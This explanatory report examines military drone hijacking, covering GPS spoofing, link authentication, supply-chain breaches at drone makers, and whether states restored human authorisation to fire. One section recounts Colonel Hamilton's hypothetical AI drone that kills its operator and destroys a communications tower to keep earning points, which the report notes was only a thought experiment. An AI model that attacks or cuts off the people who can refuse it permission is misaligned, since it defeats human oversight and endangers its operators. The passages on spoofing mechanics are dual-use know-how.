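# Hijacked military drones and the requirement for human authorisation to fire

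## What does it mean for a human to authorise a drone strike?

Military drones are aircraft that fly without a crew. Some carry missiles or bombs and return afterwards. Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones have explosives built in and are destroyed when they detonate. One-way drones can cost as little as $400, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, and officials credited drones with more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed in Ukraine by the end of 2025. People usually operate a drone through a control link, which is a radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the drone and video back.

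Software now does part of the work that drone operators used to do. Under a rule of human authorisation, a person must still decide to use force against a particular target, and the weapon does not fire without that decision. One claim is that some states had moved away from this rule and returned to it after outsiders hijacked their drones. Testing this claim requires distinguishing human authorisation from both protection against hijacking and autonomous flight, because a hijacker can take over a drone whose weapon is under a person's full control, and a drone that flies itself may still need a person's approval to attack.

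### One strike, step by step

Suppose a unit sends a one-way attack drone against artillery behind the front line. The strike has six steps: search, identify, choose a target, authorise, guide and hit.

In the simplest arrangement, a soldier searches for targets by watching the drone's video. Software can do this instead, on a much larger scale. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers platform, which analyses drone and camera feeds, can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The platform does not fire weapons, and people still validate the targets.

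Identifying an object means deciding what it is, such as a howitzer, a decoy or a farmer's truck. A person does this using the picture and whatever else the unit knows about the area. Software does it by comparing the object's shape, heat or movement with a stored pattern.

Choosing a target comes next, and most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on this step. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". Under this definition, if software labels ten vehicles as tanks, selection happens only later, when one of the ten becomes the vehicle that the weapon will attack.

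Once a target has been chosen, a person may authorise the attack, or it may go ahead without human authorisation. The pilot of a small drone chooses the target and authorises the attack with one hand movement. Larger organisations divide these steps among several people. Outlook India reports that the Israel Defence Forces maintain that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

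Guidance covers the flight from that decision to the target. The pilot can steer by video all the way in, or can mark the target and let software complete the final seconds of the attack, which is called last-mile autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry described an interceptor drone of this kind in June 2026. The operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself.

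In the strike itself, the explosive detonates or the drone releases its weapon. A person with a working control link may be able to call off the attack until very late. If the link has dropped, they can no longer do so, even though the authorisation still stands.

Under the Department of Defense directive, software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in on them, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets the weapon engages. Human authorisation therefore means deciding which targets to engage, and does not require a person to trigger the weapon at the moment of firing.

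### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI usually describe the person's place in this sequence in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human authorisation or supervision.

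If the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is tired or someone is jamming the link, a drone with a human in the loop does not attack, whereas a drone with a human on the loop goes ahead. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, for example, does not need a person to approve each interception. The argument for that design in The Cipher Brief is that waiting for approval during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

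Terms such as "human in the loop" have no fixed legal meaning, and official documents use them loosely or not at all. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) before the 2023 revision of the US directive on autonomous weapons, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy. The 2023 glossary does not define it either. US targeting doctrine from April 2026 uses the phrase for systems "in which a human initiates actions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Read literally, that is a much weaker condition than human authorisation, because a soldier who launches a drone to hunt for whatever it finds has also initiated an action.

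The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, is the usual source for matching the "loop" terms to US categories. It pairs "in the loop" with the directive's semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with its supervised ones and "out of the loop" with its autonomous ones. The pairing is useful but slightly inaccurate, because the directive's glossary defines supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, since they too can attack without anyone's approval. A government can therefore keep a promise of human supervision without requiring a human to authorise each attack.

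### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Some quotations of the first definition end with "human operator", which was the 2012 wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the later edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

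The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses almost the same core definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. This means that after a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, speed or a radar signal that fits a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

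In this arrangement, a person still decides to activate the weapon, and in doing so approves an area, a length of time and a class of objects. On the ICRC's reading of the law, that person must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make in that area and time would be lawful. Human authorisation is narrower and easier to state, because the person approves firing at a specific target, such as a particular howitzer, at that moment.

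Under the ICRC's definition, autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous. The definition excludes a drone that navigates by itself or locks on to a target someone has already defined, as well as software that only advises a commander. A weapon can meet the definition without containing any AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas the US directive does not apply to mines. Their different purposes may partly explain this, since the ICRC wants new treaty law and the directive sorts American weapons by how much internal review they need.

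No treaty settles what counts as human authorisation of a drone strike. *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, refers to a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In November 2026 states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

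### Three drones that can share an airframe

An observer on the ground could not tell apart three drones of the same make, with the same motors, camera and warhead, even if they were controlled differently. One could be remotely piloted, another could have last-mile autonomy, and the third could be self-selecting, meaning that its software chooses what to attack.

| Step | Remotely piloted | Last-mile autonomy | Self-selecting |
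|---|---|---|---|
| Search and identify | A person, perhaps with software cues | A person, perhaps with software cues | Software, within an area a person has set |
| Choose the target | A person | A person | Software |
| Authorise | A person | A person, before the software takes over | Nobody, for the particular target |
| Guide and hit | A person, over the control link | Software | Software |
| Needs the control link | Until the hit | Until the software locks on | Not after launch, unless someone supervises |
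| Place of the human | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop, or out of it |

Much of the interest in the two more automated designs comes from their reduced dependence on the control link. Jamming near a target can cut off a remotely piloted drone just when the pilot needs the link most. With last-mile autonomy, the human decides a little earlier, while the link still works. A self-selecting drone needs no link at that stage. But as Outlook India stresses, resistance to jamming does not itself make a drone autonomous. A drone may find its way by camera when satellite navigation fails and still wait for someone to approve the target.

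A single product can fit more than one column. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones from the American company Anduril. They can carry out an entire mission without help, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But in 2023 the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in the field, in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. The Altius therefore belongs in the self-selecting column by capability, although policy makes it a human-in-the-loop weapon. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American firm AeroVironment, were closer to plain last-mile autonomy. A pilot flew the weapon until the final dive, and software could then pursue the selected target even if the connection failed.

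Weapons that select their own targets are not new either. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy could detect and attack radar transmitters on its own. More recently, Ukrainian intelligence has said that the Russian V2U can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Outsiders disagree about what some other drones did. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

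If policy alone can determine whether a drone needs human authorisation to fire, a state could restore or drop that requirement by changing orders or settings, without visibly altering its weapons. Evidence of such a change would have to come from published rules, leaked orders or testimony from drone operators.

The border between last-mile and self-selecting drones is also less sharp than it looks in the table, because an operator may select a group rather than a single object. Under the Department of Defense directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank in general does not. The chair of the UN expert group recorded a similar understanding in a transcribed session in September 2026. A group counts as the humans' choice if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined it themselves. If they gave the system only a category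 and it selects which objects in that category to attack, the weapon can still count as autonomous.

Just Security describes a case that is hard to place on either side of this line. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The longer the gap between the human decision and the strike, the less that decision determines what the drone hits.

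Drone software may already have selected a target that no human authorised. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had directed it towards the station, and its software then selected what to hit, probably propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India. If the operators had chosen the station as their target, the software selected only the point of impact, but if they had only sent the drone to a promising area, the software selected the target and nobody authorised it. The reporting relies on recovered wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

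### What a hijacking can and cannot show

A drone is hijacked when an outsider takes command of it or steers it by deception. Jamming blocks the drone's control or navigation signals by drowning them out. Spoofing sends the drone false signals, usually satellite-navigation signals, that it accepts as real. It counts as hijacking only when an outsider uses it to steer the drone. Video interception lets an outsider watch the drone's camera feed but not control the drone. Hacking a manufacturer gives an intruder access to its computers and perhaps its designs, but not to drones in flight unless the intruder can also tamper with the software or parts the company supplies.

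News reports can easily confuse hijacking with other kinds of interference, but only hijacking gives someone else control of the drone. The Department of Defense directive lists cyber-attacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming and spoofing as separate causes of weapon failure.

Suppose an outsider seizes the control link of an armed, remotely piloted drone. A person still chooses each target and gives each order to fire, as before the attack, but it is now the wrong person. The drone failed to distinguish its own operator's commands from a stranger's. A rule that someone must authorise each strike was already in force. A hijacking of this kind therefore cannot by itself show that a state had removed people from the decision to fire, and a state that responded by demanding human authorisation would be demanding what it already had. A state can return to human authorisation only if it has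 first fielded weapons that could attack without it.

The popular claim thus contains four separate questions, and a yes to one of them does not carry over to the next.

1. Did outsiders hijack armed military drones? Cases of jamming, intercepted video or stolen company files do not count, and a hijacked surveillance drone with no weapon counts for less.

2. Did any state change its rules because of a hijacking? That takes a looser rule beforehand, a stricter one afterwards and some evidence that the hijacking was the reason. A new policy that merely came later is not enough.

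3. Would requiring human authorisation help against a hijacker? Much depends on whether someone who can take over the drone can also send the approval.

4. Does the requirement last once a war puts pressure on it? A government can keep the rule on paper while its operators approve targets faster than they can examine them, or it can give up the rule altogether.

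## Which military drones have been hijacked, and how?

Outsiders have hijacked armed drones, mainly by sending them off course. The clearest examples come from the war in Ukraine, where each side sends false navigation signals to the other's one-way attack drones. Iran and Russia also claim to have landed enemy drones by electronic means, in 2011 and 2018 respectively. None of the main public cases shows an outsider taking over a drone and firing its weapon at the drone's owner.

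Several well-known drone security breaches were not hijackings. Iraqi militants watched video from American drones but never controlled the aircraft. Malware infected computers at an American drone base but did not reach the flight-control system. Most attacks on drone makers reached company computers, not aircraft.

### Four routes to a takeover

A drone needs a way to tell its operator's commands from a stranger's. On a well-protected control link, each command carries a cryptographic signature, which the drone checks before acting. This check, called authentication, is separate from encryption, which hides messages from eavesdroppers. Without authentication, a drone may carry out any command that arrives in the right format.

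In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory about a weakness in PX4, a common autopilot program. Drones running PX4 may by default accept commands without verifying who sent them, according to DroneDJ, a drone news site, and the flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker would first need access to the network the drone uses. The advisory contains no report of anyone hijacking a military drone this way.

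An attacker who gains access to a poorly authenticated link can do whatever the operator can do over that link. That includes firing, if the order to release a weapon travels over the same link with no separate check. If release needs its own code or switch, the attacker can only fly the drone. This separate step offers less protection on one-way attack drones, because an attacker can fly an armed warhead into a building without a release command.

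An attacker can also misdirect a drone by transmitting false navigation signals instead of commands. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position by comparing how long signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 kilometres away (AP, *Europe faces a Ukrainian drone problem as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, 2026). A transmitter on the ground can send a stronger imitation of those signals, which makes the receiver calculate a false position.

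The false signal moves the drone through the drone's own autopilot. Wilson and Donnelly describe the usual arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper. One control loop compares the drone's current coordinates with its intended coordinates and sets a velocity. Another turns that velocity into motor thrust. Suppose the false signal indicates that the drone is one kilometre east of where it really is. With every component working as designed, the autopilot flies the drone one kilometre west to correct the apparent error.

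Spoofing gives an attacker some, often crude, control over where a drone flies but no access to its camera or weapons, so the attacker cannot make a larger drone fire its missiles. Spoofing a one-way attack drone can be just as lethal, because the drone carries its warhead to the wrong place. A person may have authorised a strike on a refinery before launch, but the warhead then explodes somewhere that nobody authorised.

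Some newer drones navigate by camera to avoid this problem. Wilson and Donnelly point out that cameras have weaknesses too, since printed patterns on or near a tank can make recognition software miss it or mistake it for something harmless. These patterns may protect the tank, but they do not give anyone control of the drone.

An intruder inside the ground station can send commands with the station's real signatures, so they pass the drone's authentication check. Attacking through an update server, which sends new software to drones and ground stations, is slower but can affect more machines, because one altered file can reach every machine that installs it. Either method could in principle let an intruder release a weapon if the station or altered software controls it, but plenty of ground software only plans routes.

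Well-protected military drones are more exposed here than on the radio link. The American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 generally have robust encryption and secure data links, writes Zeniewski, in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security*, a feature for the defence publisher Janes. They can still be vulnerable if an attacker gets into their firmware updates, ground stations or supply chains. (Firmware is the software that runs a device's hardware.)

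An attacker can also target the company that makes the drone or its parts. A tampered radio or flight controller could contain a backdoor before the drone reaches its first user. A tampered flight controller might let the attacker release a weapon if it is wired to the release mechanism, but a tampered battery monitor would not. In practice, intruders at drone companies usually steal designs or passwords, or wipe servers. Stolen designs may help someone find a weakness later.

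### The American cases, 2009 to 2012

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been recording live video from American Predator drones with commercial software that cost about $26. US forces had found the recordings on captured laptops. The video link from the drone to troops on the ground was unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable receiver could watch. Officials told the newspaper they had no evidence that militants had taken control of the aircraft. The video could still show militants which roads and buildings the Americans were observing.

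Two years later, Wired reported that a computer virus had infected systems at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predators and Reapers over Afghanistan and elsewhere. The first reports described a program that logged pilots' keystrokes. The Air Force disputed this and said the malware was a common type that steals login details, found on a support network separate from the system that flies the aircraft. Nobody has shown that the malware's makers were targeting drones. But ordinary malware did reach computers close to drone crews, carried on portable hard drives that the crews used to move data.

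Iran's capture of an RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone, is the most disputed case. Iran announced in December 2011 that it had brought the drone down, and then showed it on television, largely intact. President Obama asked for it back, so the capture itself is not in doubt. American officials blamed a malfunction, while Iranian officials credited their electronic-warfare units. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the control link, which made the drone switch to autopilot, and had then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan.

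The engineer's account is technically coherent, but American military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to counterfeit than civilian ones. Spoofing would have worked only if the RQ-170 had fallen back on civilian signals or had some other flaw, and no public evidence settles whether it did. Iran would also have had an aircraft to display if the drone had lost its link and glided down. The RQ-170 had no weapons, so even if Iran's version is true, the hijackers gained no control over a decision to fire.

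In June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin, led by Todd Humphreys, tested spoofing on a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, while officials from the Department of Homeland Security watched. The drone was hovering by satellite navigation. From several hundred metres away, the team transmitted counterfeit civilian signals that at first matched the real ones, so the receiver switched to them without an obvious jump. The team then made the drone's calculated position drift upwards. The autopilot descended to correct for the false climb, and the drone dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took manual control.

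That trial is the best evidence that spoofing can move a drone in flight, because the team controlled the conditions and published what it did. But the team tested only its own civilian drone, which had an unencrypted receiver and was hovering at a known location. Pushing a hovering drone down is easier than guiding a fast one to a chosen runway in another country. The result makes the Iranian account more plausible but does not confirm it.

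### Drones that came down or changed course in combat

On the night of 5 January 2018, thirteen small drones attacked Russia's Khmeimim air base and its naval facility at Tartus, both in Syria. Russia's defence ministry said air defences shot down seven and electronic-warfare units took control of the other six. It said three of those six landed outside the base and three exploded on hitting the ground. The ministry displayed recovered drones, which were crude, with small engines, home-made bombs and satellite navigation.

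The wreckage supports the claim that some of the drones came down nearly whole. It is less clear that anyone "took control" of them, because the ministry described drones that followed pre-programmed coordinates, which leaves an outsider few commands to imitate. The most likely explanation is interference with satellite navigation, which may have steered the drones down or may only have left them lost. Only Russia has given an account of how it happened. If that account is accurate, Khmeimim is the best-known capture of armed drones in flight, although an armed group built the drones and they did not belong to any state's military.

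The scale is far greater in Ukraine, where Russia launches large numbers of Shaheds, one-way attack drones of Iranian design. Many never reach a target even though nobody shoots them down. On one night in late November 2024, Ukraine's air force counted 188 Russian drones. It said it had shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, and that five had flown into Belarus. A year earlier, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, had written that the country was deploying a system to replace real navigation signals with false ones.

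Ukraine spoofs Shaheds, but nobody outside its forces can say how many it has redirected. Drones that "disappeared" include some that couldn't determine their position because of jamming, some that broke down and some that were cheap decoys with no warhead. A Shahed that crosses into Belarus has gone the wrong way, but its track alone is not enough to tell whether someone steered it there.

The same problem arises with Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states, the most consequential recent case. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine stepped up attacks on the Russian oil ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk, close to Estonia and Finland, and some of the drones ended up in NATO countries. AP reported that one hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant and that others hit empty fuel tanks in Latvia. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) says the Latvian strike happened on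 7 May at an oil depot, where the drone exploded on impact. On 19 May a Romanian fighter on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. AP recorded no deaths or injuries from these stray drones.

Ukrainian officials apologised and said that Russian electronic interference had sent the drones off course. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said that Russia was redirecting them "deliberately". Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) cites a Lithuanian regulator who said that Russia had three spoofing antennas in its Kaliningrad exclave in early 2025 and 36 by May 2026, with a range of up to 450 kilometres. He did not explain how the range was measured. Moscow has frequently denied such accusations. Its foreign intelligence service claimed instead that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Baltic territory, but it gave no evidence, and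 the three Baltic presidents rejected the accusation.

The evidence for interference is good, and some of it comes from people who don't need interference to explain what their drones did. Reuters' Lithuanian source also said online bus timetables in Klaipėda, a port near Kaliningrad, stop working during the interference because they track the buses by GPS. The disruption peaks when Ukrainian drones attack Russia.

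The evidence that Russia chose where the drones went is weaker. Their routes to the Russian ports run along NATO's borders, so a small position error can take a drone into Latvia or Estonia even if no one intended it. A Russian unit trying only to protect Ust-Luga would cause some of the same incidents. Budrys may be right that Russia sent the drones there deliberately, but the public facts fit both explanations. The drone that forced politicians and residents of Vilnius into shelters on 20 May is even weaker evidence, because Lithuania's defence ministry called it unidentified and lost contact with it.

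Livingstone reports that spoofing has also pushed Ukrainian interceptor drones into NATO airspace. These and the long-range strike drones carry explosives, so the Baltic incidents involve armed military drones that an outsider probably diverted. The incidents count as hijackings if Russia was steering the drones, but belong with jamming and accidents if it was only disrupting their navigation. Anyone near the Latvian depot would have faced the same danger in either case.

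Many people have claimed to hijack smaller drones near the front line, but there is little proof. According to Rambler's *Российские хакеры научились взламывать дроны ВСУ* ("Russian hackers have learned to break into Ukrainian army drones"), a Russian hacker who uses the name PalachPro said that his side lands Ukrainian copters in large numbers and intercepts video from piloted attack drones. The claim is unverified, but landing small commercial copters is plausible because their makers protect many of them poorly. PalachPro also conceded that reprogramming a long-range attack drone in flight remains extremely difficult, which is perhaps the most credible part of the interview because it goes against his interest.

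As further evidence, he says that Turkish-made Bayraktar drones have suddenly begun circling over Kyiv after losing contact with their operators. Ukraine's air force did shoot down one of its own Bayraktars over the capital in May 2023 after losing control of it, and said the probable cause was a technical fault.

News.ru's *Российский оператор взломал украинский дрон* ("A Russian operator hacked a Ukrainian drone"), another Russian report, opens by claiming that an operator broke into a drone's control system. But the war correspondent it quotes, Alexander Sladkov, describes a soldier who could see the view from an approaching Ukrainian copter's camera. That is video interception, much as in Iraq in 2009, and Sladkov is not quoted as saying that the soldier flew the aircraft.

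### Attacks on the companies behind the drones

An attacker who wants to hijack many drones at once has good reason to target the firms and volunteer groups that supply their software. In the summer of 2025, someone broke into the servers of a volunteer group that calls itself Russian Hackers for the Front. The group makes "1001", a modified firmware for commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI, which both the Russian and Ukrainian armies fly. The firmware removes height and distance limits, hides the drone from a common detection tool, and makes spoofing less effective by letting the drone fly without satellite navigation.

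Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the group installs the firmware only through its own laptops, or terminals, at more than 400 service centres, to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The intruder used the group's servers to put a false message on these terminals and then shut the servers down. The group told its centres to stop using the terminals, and said it had checked the firmware installed during the previous week and found no changes.

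The group claimed to have modified 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025, at a rate of about 560 a day that spring by Shakirov's calculation. Some experts consider such totals impossible to verify. If they are roughly right, an intruder who had secretly altered the firmware could have put a backdoor into thousands of drones within weeks. The group says this did not happen, but it had good reason to reassure its users. Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack. Shakirov thinks Ukrainian intelligence is a reasonable guess, partly because Ukraine's military intelligence agency claimed part of the credit for a February 2024 attack that left users of COS Project, a similar Russian volunteer effort, unable to update their drone controllers.

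Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, confirmed on 12 November 2026 that "hostile actors" had attacked it in late October, but did not name them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms*. Ukraine flies the company's Vector reconnaissance aircraft, as do the German armed forces, under the name Falke.

The more serious details come from the press. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*, summarising Der Spiegel's reporting, says the intruders disguised malicious code as an update to QBase, the company's ground-control and flight-planning program. The package reached Bundeswehr servers and other customers' systems, where security checks found it before it got to any aircraft. The code could have let the affected installations receive unauthorised instructions. The Financial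 Times gave a similar account of the update. Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*, a Romanian summary of the newspaper's report, attributes this account to one unnamed source and adds that two others told the paper the Bundeswehr had suspended its use of the company's drones.

Germany's defence ministry did not comment on the suspension, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff*. The company says users face no risk in operating its drones. That assurance and the press reports could both be true if the checks caught the package in time. An intruder on the planning system might have learned or changed where a Vector would fly, a serious matter for the soldiers relying on it. But the Vector is a reconnaissance drone, so the attack offered no obvious way to fire a weapon.

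In July 2026, an attacker hijacked the web address of CubePilot, an Australian maker of autopilots. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* reports that the intruder changed the settings that direct visitors to the company's sites, and could therefore send them to other computers and collect their passwords. CubePilot regained control the same day, but asked customers not to install any firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished its checks. Hollingworth's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’* reports that the company says it supplies guidance systems to Ukraine, so altered firmware might have ended up in weapons. Neither report describes a drone that received altered firmware.

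Other operations went after information or tried to stop production:

- In July 2025 Ukrainian hackers claimed to have taken over and destroyed the network of Gaskar Integration, a Russian drone maker, and to have copied 47 terabytes of engineering data. The figures, which Vercara (2025) relayed in a security bulletin, are the hackers' own.

- Since February 2026 a group that researchers call GhostShell has sent booby-trapped drone manuals to organisations in Ukraine's drone supply chain, posing as the interceptor maker Besomar. The files install programs that map the victim's network and steal data, according to 24tv.ua's *Хакеры атакуют цепочку поставок дронов для Украины* ("Hackers are attacking the drone supply chain for Ukraine"), which does not report a drone takeover.

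### What the attackers achieved

The table separates four outcomes. "Watching" means seeing the drone's video, and "diverting" means changing its course. "Capturing" means bringing it down in a recoverable state. "Firing" means using its weapon against a target the attacker chose.

| Case | Watching | Diverting | Capturing | Firing | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator video, Iraq, reported 2009 | Yes | No | No | No | US officials acknowledged the interception |
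| Creech malware, 2011 | No evidence | No | No | No | Air Force confirmed malware outside the flight controls |
| RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | Unknown | Iran's claim | Yes | No, unarmed | Capture certain, cause in dispute |
| University of Texas trial, 2012 | No | Yes | No, safety pilot stepped in | No, unarmed | Controlled and published experiment |
| Khmeimim and Tartus, 2018 | No claim | Russia's claim | Russia's claim, with wreckage | No | Russian defence ministry only |
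| Shaheds over Ukraine | No claim | Yes, number unknown | Unclear | No confirmed case | Ukrainian air force and commanders |
| Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states, 2026 | No claim | Probable, intent in dispute | No | Explosion in Latvia, no proof that Russia chose the place | Ukraine and Lithuania blame Russia, which denies such accusations |
| Ukrainian copters at the front | Russian claims | Russian claims | Russian claims | No claim | A hacker and a war correspondent |
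| "1001" firmware, 2025 | No | No | No | No | The victim group's own account |
| Quantum Systems, October 2026 | No evidence | No | No | No | Company confirmed the breach, unnamed sources gave details |
| CubePilot, July 2026 | No | No | No | No | Company confirmed the breach |

The firing column may be empty for several reasons. To fire a missile from a captured drone, an attacker needs working access to the weapon as well as the flight controls, and needs it before the owner notices. Most of the drones that outsiders demonstrably reached had no separate weapon to fire. Some cases may also have been kept secret. Antena 3, summarising the Financial Times report, calls the Quantum Systems breach a rare public example of a successful attack on the defence sector, which tries to keep such breaches hidden. An army would have stronger reasons than a company to conceal that its own drone had fired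 on its troops.

The explosion in Latvia comes closest to the feared outcome, because Latvia supports Ukraine and the warhead was Ukrainian. Even there, an attacker would have needed only to falsify the drone's position, and no one would have had to approve a new target or send an order to fire.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference a story, since widely shared, about an AI-controlled drone in a simulation. The drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone supposedly killed the operator for preventing it from earning points and then, once trained not to do that, destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

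The Air Force never ran the simulation that Hamilton described, no real drone flew, and nobody died. In *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, Demarest (2023) reported that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied it and called the episode "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton also said that he had misspoken.

Even if Hamilton's story were true, it would not be a hijacking, because no outsider takes control of the drone. It concerns a different fear, that software rewarded for destroying targets might work around the person who can refuse permission to fire. In his telling, the imaginary drone already needed human authorisation, and it attacked its operator because of that requirement.

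## Have states returned to human authorisation because of hijackings?

There is no public evidence that any state has returned to human authorisation because of hijackings. Governments that found security weaknesses in their drones responded by encrypting links, grounding aircraft or banning suspect parts. US forces did once put people back in charge of firing the Patriot air-defence missile, which could fire by itself, but they did so because Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft.

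A confirmed case would have to pass three tests:

1. Before the takeover, the state let some weapon attack without human authorisation. A weapon with a human on the loop counts, because it attacks unless somebody stops it.

2. After the takeover, the state forbade such attacks. The ban could cover a single type of drone or a single unit, but it has to change who decides to fire. A speech about the importance of human control is not enough.

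3. Good evidence links the ban to the takeover, such as an order that gives the reason or testimony from someone involved in the decision.

Most of the known takeovers and breaches fail the first test, because the drones were unarmed or people had already chosen their targets.

A change in national policy would probably become public. Many defence ministries publish their policies on autonomous weapons, and a government that restored human authorisation would have good reason to publicise it while the UN debates the subject. But a change to one unit's orders, or to the settings on one type of drone, could stay secret for years. For example, some time after the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the US military added a control that stopped the missiles from firing without an operator's consent. John Hawley, an army psychologist, described it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), almost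 eight years after the shootdowns.

A government might also announce a new rule but not disclose the hijacking that prompted it. The lack of a public case is therefore strong evidence that no state has openly returned to human authorisation because of a hijacking, but much weaker evidence that none has done so quietly.

Some people argue that the threat of hijacking is a reason to keep humans involved. In *Britain is racing to build killer drones*, an opinion article for the British broadcaster LBC, Hellander recommends a human in the loop as one of two main safeguards against hackers. This person would shut down a compromised drone before it did harm, which is closer to a human on the loop. Hellander, who runs a company that sells AI infrastructure, names no government that has followed this advice because of a hijacking.

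### Encryption, bans on parts and a grounded fleet

When the Wall Street Journal revealed in December 2009 that Iraqi militants had recorded Predator video, American officials said they were working to encrypt the feeds to stop outsiders from watching. There was no human authorisation to restore, because crews on the ground already made the decision to fire. Encryption was slow because it involved the ground network as well as the aircraft. In October 2012 Wired reported that only 30 to 50 percent of Predators and Reapers were sending fully encrypted video, and that the military did not expect to finish until 2014.

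The response to the 2011 malware at Creech Air Force Base was equally practical. According to Wired, the Air Force told drone units to stop using the portable drives that had carried the infection.

American limits on foreign components came later and did not follow a known hijacking of an American military drone. In August 2017 the US Army told its units to stop using DJI drones, citing military research into their cyber vulnerabilities. Congress went further in December 2019 with the National Defense Authorization Act for 2020, which, with some exceptions, bars the Department of Defense from buying or operating drones that are made in China or have Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software. These rules restrict who can build the drones and do not change who decides to fire.

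India's restrictions began after a deadly border clash with China in the Galwan Valley in 2020. That July the government required bidders from countries sharing a land border with India to register and get clearance before competing for public contracts, according to Indian Defense News' *India's Quiet War To Purge Chinese Technology From Its Armoury* (2026). In 2023 it barred domestic makers of military drones from using Chinese components, including cameras, radio equipment and software.

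In February 2025 India cancelled three contracts for 400 logistics drones, worth more than 2.3 billion rupees, because the manufacturer had used Chinese parts. Mint's *Govt scraps 3 deals to procure 400 defence drones with Chinese parts*, which summarises a Times of India report, quotes an unnamed source who warned that "an adversary can seize control of a drone" and that the electronics might contain a backdoor. Most of the drones were meant for the disputed border with China.

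According to the same report, an Indian infantry unit lost control of a drone in August 2024, and it crossed into Pakistani-held Kashmir. Another unnamed source blamed a technical glitch and said the army was generally happy with the more than 180 drones of that type in service. The stated reason for the cancellation was therefore the risk of a takeover, not a confirmed takeover. The cancelled drones were for carrying supplies, so the decision was not about human authorisation to fire.

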